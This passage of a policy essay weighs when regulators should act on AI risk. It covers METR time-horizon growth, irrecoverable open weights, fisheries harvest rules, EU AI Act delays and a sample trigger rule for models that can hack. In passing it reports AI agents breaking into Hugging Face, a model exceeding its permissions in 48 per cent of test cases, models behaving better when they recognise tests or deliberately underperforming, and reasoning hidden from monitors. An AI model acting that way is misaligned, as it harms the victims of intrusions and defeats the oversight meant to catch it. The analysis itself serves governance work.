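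SB 53 contributed less to the evidence than its supporters had hoped. It required companies to describe their safety practices, which let outsiders hold them to what they had written. It also let legislators discuss a specific gap in the law in August, when officials had to explain why the largest known AI break-in did not count under it. But nearly all of the important facts came from Hugging Face, voluntary disclosures, and investigators OpenAI chose to let in.

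Newsom also waited for evidence that real companies had become victims. By February 2026 OpenAI had classed a released model as High in cybersecurity, and the *International AI Safety Report* had found robust evidence of risks in that area. Newsom's own panel had said in 2025 that such predictions could justify action. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, complained to Mission Local that national security officials plan their response before an attack.

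Newsom never stated a threshold, so nobody can say whether the break-ins met it. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had urged him to veto SB 1047, said after the break-ins that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna prefers federal regulation. Lofgren had complained in her letter that there was little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and a sceptic could still make that narrow complaint.

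Critics on the other side accuse Newsom of abandoning his own standard. The R Street Institute, which favours limited government, objected to his 2026 order on what AI vendors must certify to win state contracts, signed about 18 months after the veto. The order used terms such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy" without defining them, and gave officials no empirical method for judging a company's answers. In R Street's view, the order applied rules without regard to context, as the veto had condemned.

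That criticism is fair for the purchasing order but less so for the September order. Newsom asked for advice before proposing a law, consulted specialists, and could point to documented incidents that matched most of the measures he wanted. The summer's incidents support monitoring tests and reporting break-ins, but the case for capping recursive self-improvement is based mostly on forecasts. His 2025 panel would have accepted forecasts as evidence, though in his veto message he seemed to treat them as insufficient.

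The 2026 experts had about eight weeks, compared with almost nine months for the 2025 experts. Becerra says he will "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to", but he has not said what evidence would lead him to tighten or relax the rules.

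## How the stakes of AI rise while a rule waits

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and his agencies recommended similar measures in November 2026. During those 26 months, AI models became more capable, more people came to depend on them, developers took irreversible steps, and the industry gained political power. Each of these changes increases the potential harm or makes it harder to act later. They happen at different speeds, but people often use a measure of capability as a proxy for all of them.

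### How fast capability grows

METR measures capability by *time horizon*. It gives models a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert, mostly by paying experts to try them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then calculates the length of task, in expert time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. A five-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

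METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. It also estimated how often the best models' horizon had doubled in each of three periods.

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a wait of *L* months. The table applies this to a wait of 26 months.

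| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 26 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 16-fold |
| 6 months | Round figure | 20-fold |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | 66-fold |
| 4 months | Round figure | 90-fold |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | About 490-fold |

Small differences in the estimated doubling time produce large differences in projected growth. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 the horizon did grow about 90-fold, but that took 32 months, which implies a doubling time of nearly five months and growth of about 37-fold in 26 months. The formula also fails for long waits. A four-month doubling time would imply two-million-fold growth over the seven years that OSHA needed to gather its evidence on benzene.

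*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended METR's tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

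Growth may also speed up as models help build their successors. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's whole human research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If a doubled pace cut the doubling time from six months to three, a 26-month wait would bring 400-fold growth instead of 20-fold.

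Outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

### Why task length is not a measure of harm

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could still make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

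However, a tenfold increase in task length does not always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal units the way a thermometer measures temperature, so nobody can strictly say that capability itself is growing exponentially.

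The tasks are also tidier than most work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how models perform in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam found that OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so the two differ in growth rate as well as level. He criticises other people's extrapolations, and METR itself warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

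Even a perfect measure of task length would leave out who uses a model, what they can reach with it and how well their targets are protected. Many long tasks, such as writing accounting software, endanger nobody. An attack on a power grid may do no damage until its last step, so a slightly better model that can complete that step may do far more harm.

In the earlier two-period example, with an even chance of getting the evidence, waiting was no longer worthwhile once the harm tripled. A 20-fold increase in task length would triple the harm if each doubling of length increased the harm by about 29 per cent. With a 90-fold increase, 18 per cent would be enough. Nobody has measured this percentage, and it probably differs greatly between hacking, weapons and fraud. Using the 20-fold or 90-fold figure as the growth in danger assumes that the percentage is 100.

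### Spread and dependence

OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. The number doubled every seven months, and at that rate it would pass the world's population in the autumn of 2027, so growth has to slow. But the harm can keep rising after the number of users levels off, if people give models more of their work and access to their email, money and computer systems.

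Dependence on AI mainly makes it harder to regulate later. Saccharin was easy to give up, but a hospital that has rebuilt its records around an AI model cannot quickly drop the model. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) describes the sunk costs of adopting AI, including moving data, redesigning processes and retraining staff. A company can reduce these costs by building its systems so that it can swap models, but it has little reason to consider how its dependence will make a future regulator's job harder.

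### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. A developer that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model, but once it publishes them, it can do none of this with downloaded copies. Users can also train the safeguards away, as Simon Lermen and colleagues did in 2023 with the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

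In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, reviewed the evidence on making AI model weights public. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to gather more and prepare to act if the risks grew. This plan was reasonable for models that developers had not yet released. But the government cannot recall weights that are already public, whatever it learns later, so each release during the wait permanently narrows its options.

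The released models are improving quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Removing the material was sensible, because users cannot restore missing knowledge as easily as they can remove a safeguard, but it cancelled less than a fifth of the gain over the previous model, which had scored 33 per cent.

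Publishing weights lets independent researchers study the models, lets small companies build on them, and makes customers less dependent on a few large suppliers. Holding weights back for six months postpones those benefits, but publishing them cannot be undone. As with Arrow and Fisher's wilderness, the option value of waiting therefore favours restricting first, provided the restriction works. It may not, because a rule in one country does little if a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model.

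The best published models are some months behind the best private ones, so a danger found in a private model gives some warning before published models may pose the same danger. A government that already had the power to act could use those months, but they would be too short to pass a new law, judging by how long California and Congress have taken.

### The industry's political weight

OpenAI and Anthropic together had yearly revenue of roughly $6.5 billion at the end of 2024, by their own figures. By July 2026 they were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Their revenue therefore doubled about every five months. Newsroom America also notes Anthropic's "blockbuster" sale of shares to the public, which gives many more investors a stake in its growth.

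The AI industry spends some of its money on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger rules.

A bigger industry does not always get weaker laws. OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in 2026, after the break-ins, when the company was far richer. The stronger reason for concern is that a large industry can outlast a scare, as Ethyl did after the deaths of 1924. If public alarm about the break-ins fades before any law passes, legislators will face companies with more money, more employees and more customers who would notice a restriction.

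### When delay multiplies the cost

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that regulators should expect some AI harms to spread like an epidemic. In a *complex system*, many parts interact, so a small failure can set off others. For example, a power cut can shut down part of the internet, which can then cause more power cuts. AI adds a common source of failure because many products run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model appears at once in every product that uses it.

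In such a system, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of acting early often just adds up. Suppose a fault has reached ten companies and each affected company passes it to one more every week. After four weeks it has reached 160. Extra safeguards costing $1 million a week would have cost $4 million over the same period, however far the fault had spread. Similarly, closing borders against a new disease can stop an outbreak in the first week, when officials know little about the disease, but may be useless two months later, when they know a lot.

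Kolt and colleagues conclude that the case for a strong measure can weaken as the evidence improves, because by then the measure no longer works. They criticise regulators who postpone decisions until somebody has met an "evidentiary burden", and suggest acting on incomplete results. For example, if the first tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, officials might tighten a safety standard without waiting for the final results or the exact probability of harm.

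The argument holds only for harms that spread, and the paper says researchers have yet to find out which AI harms do. It treats a system's connections to other systems as the central consideration, so a model in a closed environment would need less urgent treatment than one connected to the water supply. Connections can also help, because a company that runs its model on its own computers can repair it for all customers in one day, though it cannot do this for copies of published weights.

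The harm from acting early can also compound. If AI speeds up medical research and each discovery leads to others, a year's delay holds back the later discoveries too. Requiring extra safeguards after a worrying test result is unlikely to do that much harm, but a long ban on the most capable models might.

### How fast to adopt a technology whose harms are unknown

Two economic models reach opposite conclusions about the speed of adoption because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

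Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. The technology looks safer as years pass without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement justifies slower adoption, even though each year of delay then gives up more of the technology's benefits. This is because a faster-improving technology does more damage to any industry that is stuck with it, which makes it more valuable to learn about the risk before adopting.

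They also find that private companies adopt a new technology too fast when they do not bear all the damage it causes, and that a single rule for every industry generally cannot correct this. Their model suggests regulating industries differently according to how much damage a failure would do and how hard it would be to reverse adoption.

In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto argues that many harms appear only when people use a technology. If so, slow adoption delays learning about those harms, and faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems while officials can still respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption can be reversed.

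A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and suppose that a dangerous technology causes disasters at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year. After *t* years without a disaster, the probability falls to

*p*e^(−λ*t*) / (1 − *p* + *p*e^(−λ*t*)).

With *p* at 30 per cent and λ at 0.2, or one disaster every five years on average, five years without a disaster reduce the probability to 14 per cent. If disasters come only from use, and just a tenth of the economy uses the technology, λ is 0.02 and the probability falls only to 28 per cent. People then learn almost nothing from cautious adoption, though they also face only a tenth of the risk.

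The break-ins of 2026 give Gans some support, because developers and legislators learned a great deal from them and nobody was killed. But they happened in companies' own tests, so this learning did not require wide adoption. His argument is weakest for published weights and for systems that companies have come to depend on, because people who discover a harm cannot easily undo the release or the dependence. Both models are compatible with using AI widely only where mistakes are small and reversible.

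### Do thresholds arrive sooner than planned?

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that almost everyone had underestimated its progress. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the general public did worst. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, a level the companies passed before August. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

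Other forecasters have also underestimated AI capabilities. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra withdrew her forecast as much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

A third case is more closely related to safety. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, so it matters how long a task the model can complete without writing any. One team had forecast that this length, called the no-CoT time horizon, would be 30 minutes at the end of the decade. The team tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the estimate is rough because Astra did so well on the tests.

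These cases suggest that AI will tend to reach a threshold based on a test score earlier than forecast. They are weaker evidence about thresholds based on harm or judgement, which forecasters rarely score because the outcomes are hard to measure. For AI, the wait for evidence may be short while the lag in responding to it is ordinary. If a law takes two years to pass and take effect, legislators who expect a dangerous ability in three years can wait a year before starting. But if the ability arrives a year earlier than they expect, they have to start now for the law to be in force in time.

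### The case for responding to observed harm

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that its effects will arrive more slowly than its abilities, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. If they are right, most of the stakes are rising more slowly than METR's figures, and governments have longer to respond than the doubling times imply.

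They call society's *resilience*, its ability to absorb and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better-protected computer systems, for example, would help against hackers whichever AI model they used, and would be worth having even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong. Resilience also helps against the misuse of models whose weights have been published, which no later rule can withdraw.

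The argument that AI will bring change slowly is persuasive for jobs, schools and most businesses, but weaker for misuse. A criminal can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to redesign its work, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need customers.

Defences also improve. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement in a few months, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If attackers' abilities grew 90-fold during a wait and defences grew 20-fold, the gap between them would widen by a factor of only 4.5, though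 no one can reliably measure either.

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the software engineer Anthony Finkelstein, writing as prof serious (2026), objects to rules justified by conjecture about what AI might do. He fears that such rules would turn a plausible worry into a fixed constraint before anyone understands the harm, and would restrict the experiments needed to understand it, prolonging the uncertainty used to justify them. Engineers would also build the rules' assumptions into their systems, where those assumptions could remain after the rules were repealed. Large companies might welcome restrictions that their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with.

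Finkelstein proposes an observatory with access to data, reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct route to officials who can quickly restrict a use or require changes. Governments could act on evidence from tests and near misses without waiting for injuries. This is close to the process rules that Casper and his co-authors want, and it would need binding duties of its own, since SB 53 left officials without a report of the largest known AI break-in. Officials would also have to act fast, because if models' horizon doubles every four months, a response that takes a year would apply to models with eight times the horizon of those that prompted it.

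Evidence about AI arrives much faster than evidence about the climate. Scientists took 42 years to halve the range for climate sensitivity, while METR can test a new model in one or two weeks. This speed makes waiting more attractive, as in the two-period example, but the evidence goes out of date. In January 2026 METR had just doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and by May the best models were too capable for the new set to measure well. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, too wide to show whether a model had crossed a threshold such as 24 hours.

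Early rules can also fit the wrong technology. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators later had to add duties for general-purpose models. From late 2024, developers found that models gained new abilities by using more computing power to answer a question. SB 1047's training threshold would not have counted that computing power. In Tewari's model, a company should commit early only if the system it installs can benefit from most later improvements, and should otherwise run a small trial. Similarly, a duty to report break-ins would still apply after almost any change in how developers build AI, while a rule tied to one way of training might need replacing within a year.

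## Which features make a trigger lead to action

Anyone who writes a trigger rule has to decide what to measure, who judges the result, whether to fix the response in advance, what people may do in the meantime, who must supply the evidence, and whether to add a backstop date. Bush's climate promise of 2002 was weak on most of these points, so we can learn little from its failure about which matters most. Fisheries managers and American land agencies have more practice with triggers, and the European Union recently considered one for AI.

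### Harm, capability or a proxy

Harm is the most convincing thing to measure, but a rule that takes effect only after harm occurs cannot prevent the first disaster. Capability tests give earlier warning, though developers and officials can argue over what a score means. A *proxy* is something easier to measure that usually accompanies the danger, such as the computing power a developer uses to train a model.

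The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, relies on this proxy. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model is capable enough to pose *systemic risk*, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if nobody has shown that the model has caused harm. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can extend the duties to models below the threshold if they seem equally capable.

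A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, as it is roughly six times the number of weights in the model multiplied by the number of *tokens*, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Another 2 trillion tokens would take it just over. The extra text would hardly change what the model can do, but it would give the developer a new set of legal duties.

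The proxy also loses accuracy as methods improve. If developers learn to get the same ability from a third of the computing power, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁵ operations will take about 7 × 10²⁴ and fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, but it has to notice the problem first.

Conservation managers also seem to find proxies easier to act on than direct measures. *How practitioners integrate decision triggers with existing metrics in conservation monitoring* reviewed eight monitoring programmes. Managers had attached triggers to 54 per cent of their indirect measures, but to only 10 per cent of direct measures of biodiversity, such as the state of native species. This is probably because an indirect measure can suggest an obvious response. If foxes multiply, managers can control them, whereas a fall in native bird numbers may have many causes.

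### Cutting the catch by formula

Fisheries managers often decide the response in advance, as well as the threshold. A *harvest control rule* is a formula that turns an estimate of the size of a fish stock into a limit on the catch. Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues, in *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management*, trace the global adoption of such rules to a 1995 United Nations agreement that requires countries to set a target for each stock they fish and a limit to avoid crossing.

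Suppose a fish stock would weigh 1 million tonnes if nobody fished it. Under an invented rule, similar to some American ones, fishers may take 20 per cent of the stock each year while it weighs at least 400,000 tonnes, and nothing once it falls to 100,000 tonnes. Between those weights, the share they may take is 20% × (*B* − 100,000)/300,000, where *B* is the estimated stock in tonnes.

| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Share fishers may take | Catch limit (tonnes) |
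|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 20% | 100,000 |
| 400,000 | 20% | 80,000 |
| 250,000 | 10% | 25,000 |
| 150,000 | 3.3% | 5,000 |
| 100,000 or less | 0% | 0 |

When the estimate drops from 400,000 to 250,000 tonnes, the catch limit drops by 69 per cent, and no minister has to propose the cut or find votes for it. Kvamsdal and colleagues compare managers who adopt such a rule to Odysseus tied to the mast, because the rule keeps them from giving in to short-term gains. They add that managers can probably defend an unpopular cut more easily if it follows from a rule they adopted earlier.

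*Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* compared groundfish fisheries along the west coast of North America. In the American regions, the law stops fishers from targeting a stock once its estimated size falls below a set limit. In British Columbia, managers and the fisheries minister have more discretion. Under rules with such a limit, catches were closer to the target amount and less likely to exceed it. This supports automatic action, but most of the rules with limits were American, so other differences between the regions may explain part of the result.

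We also cannot assume that such rules have restored fish stocks worldwide. In *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) warn that reports of recovery depend on how researchers average very different stocks.

A formula also carries any error in the stock estimate into the catch limit. If scientists put the example stock at 350,000 tonnes when it is really 250,000, the rule allows a catch of 58,000 tonnes instead of 25,000. Fishers would then take 23 per cent of a depleted stock, more than the rule allows for a healthy one. New England has this problem. The Gulf of Maine Research Institute (2021) notes that successive estimates for most groundfish stocks there are inconsistent, and control rules have not always prevented overfishing. American managers allow for error by setting catch limits below the level that counts as overfishing. *Harvest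 control rules used in US federal fisheries management* (Smith, 2022) describes a wide variety of methods for calculating that margin.

Exceptions to the rules allow political pressure to affect the response again. In all six cases that Kvamsdal and colleagues examined, at least one provision weakened the link between the estimate and the response. A common provision limits how much the catch can change in one year. If the example rule limited the change to 10 per cent, the catch could fall only from 80,000 tonnes to 72,000, which would be 29 per cent of the remaining fish. Governments have also revised harvest control rules during crises, when following them would hurt the most.

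Few AI proposals would make the response this automatic. In 2026, Californian and federal politicians proposed emergency powers that would let officials halt a dangerous model, but someone would still have to decide to use them.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

American agencies that manage public land and wildlife often approve a project before they know its full effects and promise to adjust the plan later, a practice they call *adaptive management*. *Decision-making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* (Schultz and Nie, 2012) defines a trigger in such a plan as a commitment, negotiated beforehand, to take certain actions if monitoring gives a certain result. For example, an agency might allow gas drilling near nesting birds and promise to restrict it if the number of nests falls by a fifth.

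Schultz and Nie found that, in six cases, outsiders had limited means of enforcing an agency's promises to monitor or to act. If an agency runs short of money and stops counting nests, a trigger that depends on the count can't go off. In *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, Nie and Schultz (2011) explain that agencies have often valued adaptive management for its flexibility, discretion and speed, all of which a binding trigger would reduce.

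Agencies and their critics also disagree about how cautious a trigger should be and what baseline to use, according to *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012), a later journal article. If an agency starts counting nests after drilling has begun, it will miss any birds that have already left, much as Kehoe missed the effects of lead by comparing people who had all absorbed it. The article still favours triggers, because they commit an agency in advance to reconsidering its plan at certain points. But outsiders need a way to enforce that commitment.

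### Rules that plan for their own revision

Thresholds go out of date, so a rule also needs someone to check whether its threshold still makes sense. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) collected 32 American initiatives for reviewing existing rules. They counted an initiative as *planned adaptation* if the government had committed to reconsidering a policy and was gathering new evidence for that purpose.

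Only five programmes qualified, covering air quality, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Even this overstates how common the practice is, because the researchers started with programmes that people had already described as reviews. Six of the rejected cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, or studied their rules without changing them. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on how its rules had worked, but staff told the researchers they knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

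McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons why planned adaptation is rare. Officials worry that companies will not respect a rule that may soon change, that reversing a rule will make them look weak, and that reviews will use up money they need for new rules. Companies may prefer a bad rule they can plan around to one that keeps changing. In the most prominent cases, the pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agency, usually from Congress.

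All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide what to do about it. In 1974, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the accident investigators' advice. Congress then made the investigators independent. The regulator's staff may help investigate a crash but take no part in deciding its cause. By one official count, the authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of the investigators' recommendations.

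McCray and colleagues did not test whether programmes without this separation do worse, so the separation may not be why these five work. But it would address a weakness in AI companies' thresholds, which is that each company judges its own models.

The air quality programme shows how reviews can improve a proxy. Congress told EPA to review its standards for common pollutants every five years. EPA has often been late, and began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. Even so, it stopped measuring all airborne particles together and began to limit those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. It made these changes as research found that the smallest particles were most strongly linked to illness. Congress later funded a ten-year research programme on particles to inform future reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that a scheduled review encourages this kind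 of research, because few people will pay to study a question officials consider closed.

The EU's compute threshold will need similar attention, and more often than every five years.

### Who must produce the evidence

A trigger that depends on a test cannot work if nobody runs the test. EPA ordered few tests of industrial chemicals when it had to justify each one and companies could keep selling the chemicals in the meantime. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them, though it does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

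A stricter default would require a licence before acting. Mingdong He objects to this in a paper whose abstract appears in Solum (2026), *He on the Form of an AI Rule*. He argues that the choice between prohibiting conduct and licensing it matters more than how strict a rule is, and that licensing is justified for medicines but not for research on the most capable AI models. He also cites evidence from European privacy law that compliance costs fall as companies get larger, so licensing may favour big developers. But prohibitions have limits too, since laws against hacking did not stop AI agents from breaking into Hugging Face in 2026.

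Some researchers want governments to improve measurement before arguing about how strict rules should be. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, propose a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for qualified examiners to test models throughout their life, and argues that better tests would let governments make policy faster and with more confidence.

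This is a good argument for measurement and, in part, for strict triggers, since a government can justify halting a model only if it trusts the test. Measurement also offers some protection against false alarms. If officials counted AI-assisted fraud the same way every year, they could see whether it was growing and whether a rule had reduced it. But the argument is a weaker reason to postpone all stricter rules. Companies hold much of the data, so a reliable count would itself require binding duties on them, and a count of past harm gives little warning of a rare disaster. Measuring first also becomes open-ended deferral if there is no deadline.

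### Europe drops a trigger and keeps the dates

The AI Act sets heavier duties for *high-risk* systems, including those used in hiring, education, policing and border control, and for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. By 2025, the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

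In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger. The duties would start some months after the Commission decided that standards, guidelines or other aids were ready, with backstop dates in case it never made that decision. Parliament and the member states' governments then removed the trigger and turned the backstops into fixed start dates.

| | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final amendment, July 2026 |
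|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and policing | Six months after the Commission's decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law | Twelve months after the decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

According to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, members wanted fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty". *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service, shows that businesses were divided. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted to tie the duties to the standards because its members would depend on those standards. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for the fixed dates that Parliament adopted. Campaign groups and citizens questioned whether any delay was needed.

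The amendment kept the latest possible start date but removed the chance of an earlier one. If the Commission had found the standards ready in December 2026, the duties for hiring and policing systems would have begun in June 2027. Given how late the standards were, the amendment may have delayed the duties by only a few months, or not at all. It also removed an incentive for the industry experts who help write European standards to work slowly, because under the trigger, late standards would have postponed their own employers' duties.

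The trigger concerned whether companies were ready to comply, not how dangerous the systems were. No new finding that high-risk systems were safer prompted the delay. Niestadt reports a Commission estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. But the Commission called its changes technical and did no separate impact assessment, so legislators had an official estimate of the savings but no formal assessment of what the public might lose.

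Legislators can move any start date they set, even one that looks firm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the original start date, appeared in the official journal on 24 July, nine days before most of the duties were due to begin. The amendment also lets companies keep selling a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start, as long as they do not significantly change its design. Companies therefore have a reason to release systems before the deadline, and each postponement gives them more time to do so.

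American fisheries law discourages delay by requiring many overfished stocks to recover within ten years. *Examining the 10-Year Rebuilding Dilemma for U.S. Fish Stocks* explains that managers who tolerate overfishing early in that period may have to cut catches drastically near the end to meet the deadline, so they have a reason to stop it at once.

### An AI trigger rule in full

The following hypothetical rule settles every choice. It concerns models that can break into computer systems without human help.

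| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and any other model the regulator judges equally capable |
| Evidence | A laboratory chosen by the regulator sets the model ten break-ins on copies of well-defended company networks, with its safeguards off. The developer pays and gives full access. |
| Threshold | The model succeeds in at least five of the ten, or breaks into any outside organisation's systems |
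| Action | Within 72 hours, the developer stops all use of the model except on isolated computers, until the laboratory confirms that new safeguards work |
| Default | Once the regulator has approved a laboratory, nobody may release a covered model without a test result |
| Backstop | If the regulator has approved no laboratory by 1 January 2028, the restrictions apply to every covered model from that date |
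| Revision | An independent panel reviews the test every six months. Any looser threshold takes effect a year later and never applies to models already tested. |

The proxy could still miss dangerous models. A developer might train a small model on the answers of a larger one and stay below 10²⁵ operations, and the regulator could add that model only if it knew how capable it was. The test covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at fraud would pass. The test could also give false alarms if the copied networks were easier to enter than real ones.

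Developers could also game the test, because ten attempts leave a lot to luck. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time has a 17 per cent chance of scoring four or lower and passing. If its developer may submit three slightly different versions and release any that passes, the chance of at least one passing is 42 per cent. Luck can also hurt developers, since a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent has a 15 per cent chance of scoring five or higher and triggering the rule. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, the stronger model would pass only about 2 per cent of the time, and the weaker one would almost never trigger the rule. More attempts would not help if the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

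Finally, politicians could rewrite the threshold. Suppose the country's largest AI company has a model that scores six, and a foreign rival is about to release a similar one. The company would say the test was outdated and the delay would lead to job losses, and it might be right about both. The revision clause would stop the regulator from quietly raising the threshold to eight, and the old threshold would stay in force during any argument, as the old cuts do under the ozone treaty. But the legislature could still replace the whole rule in a single vote.
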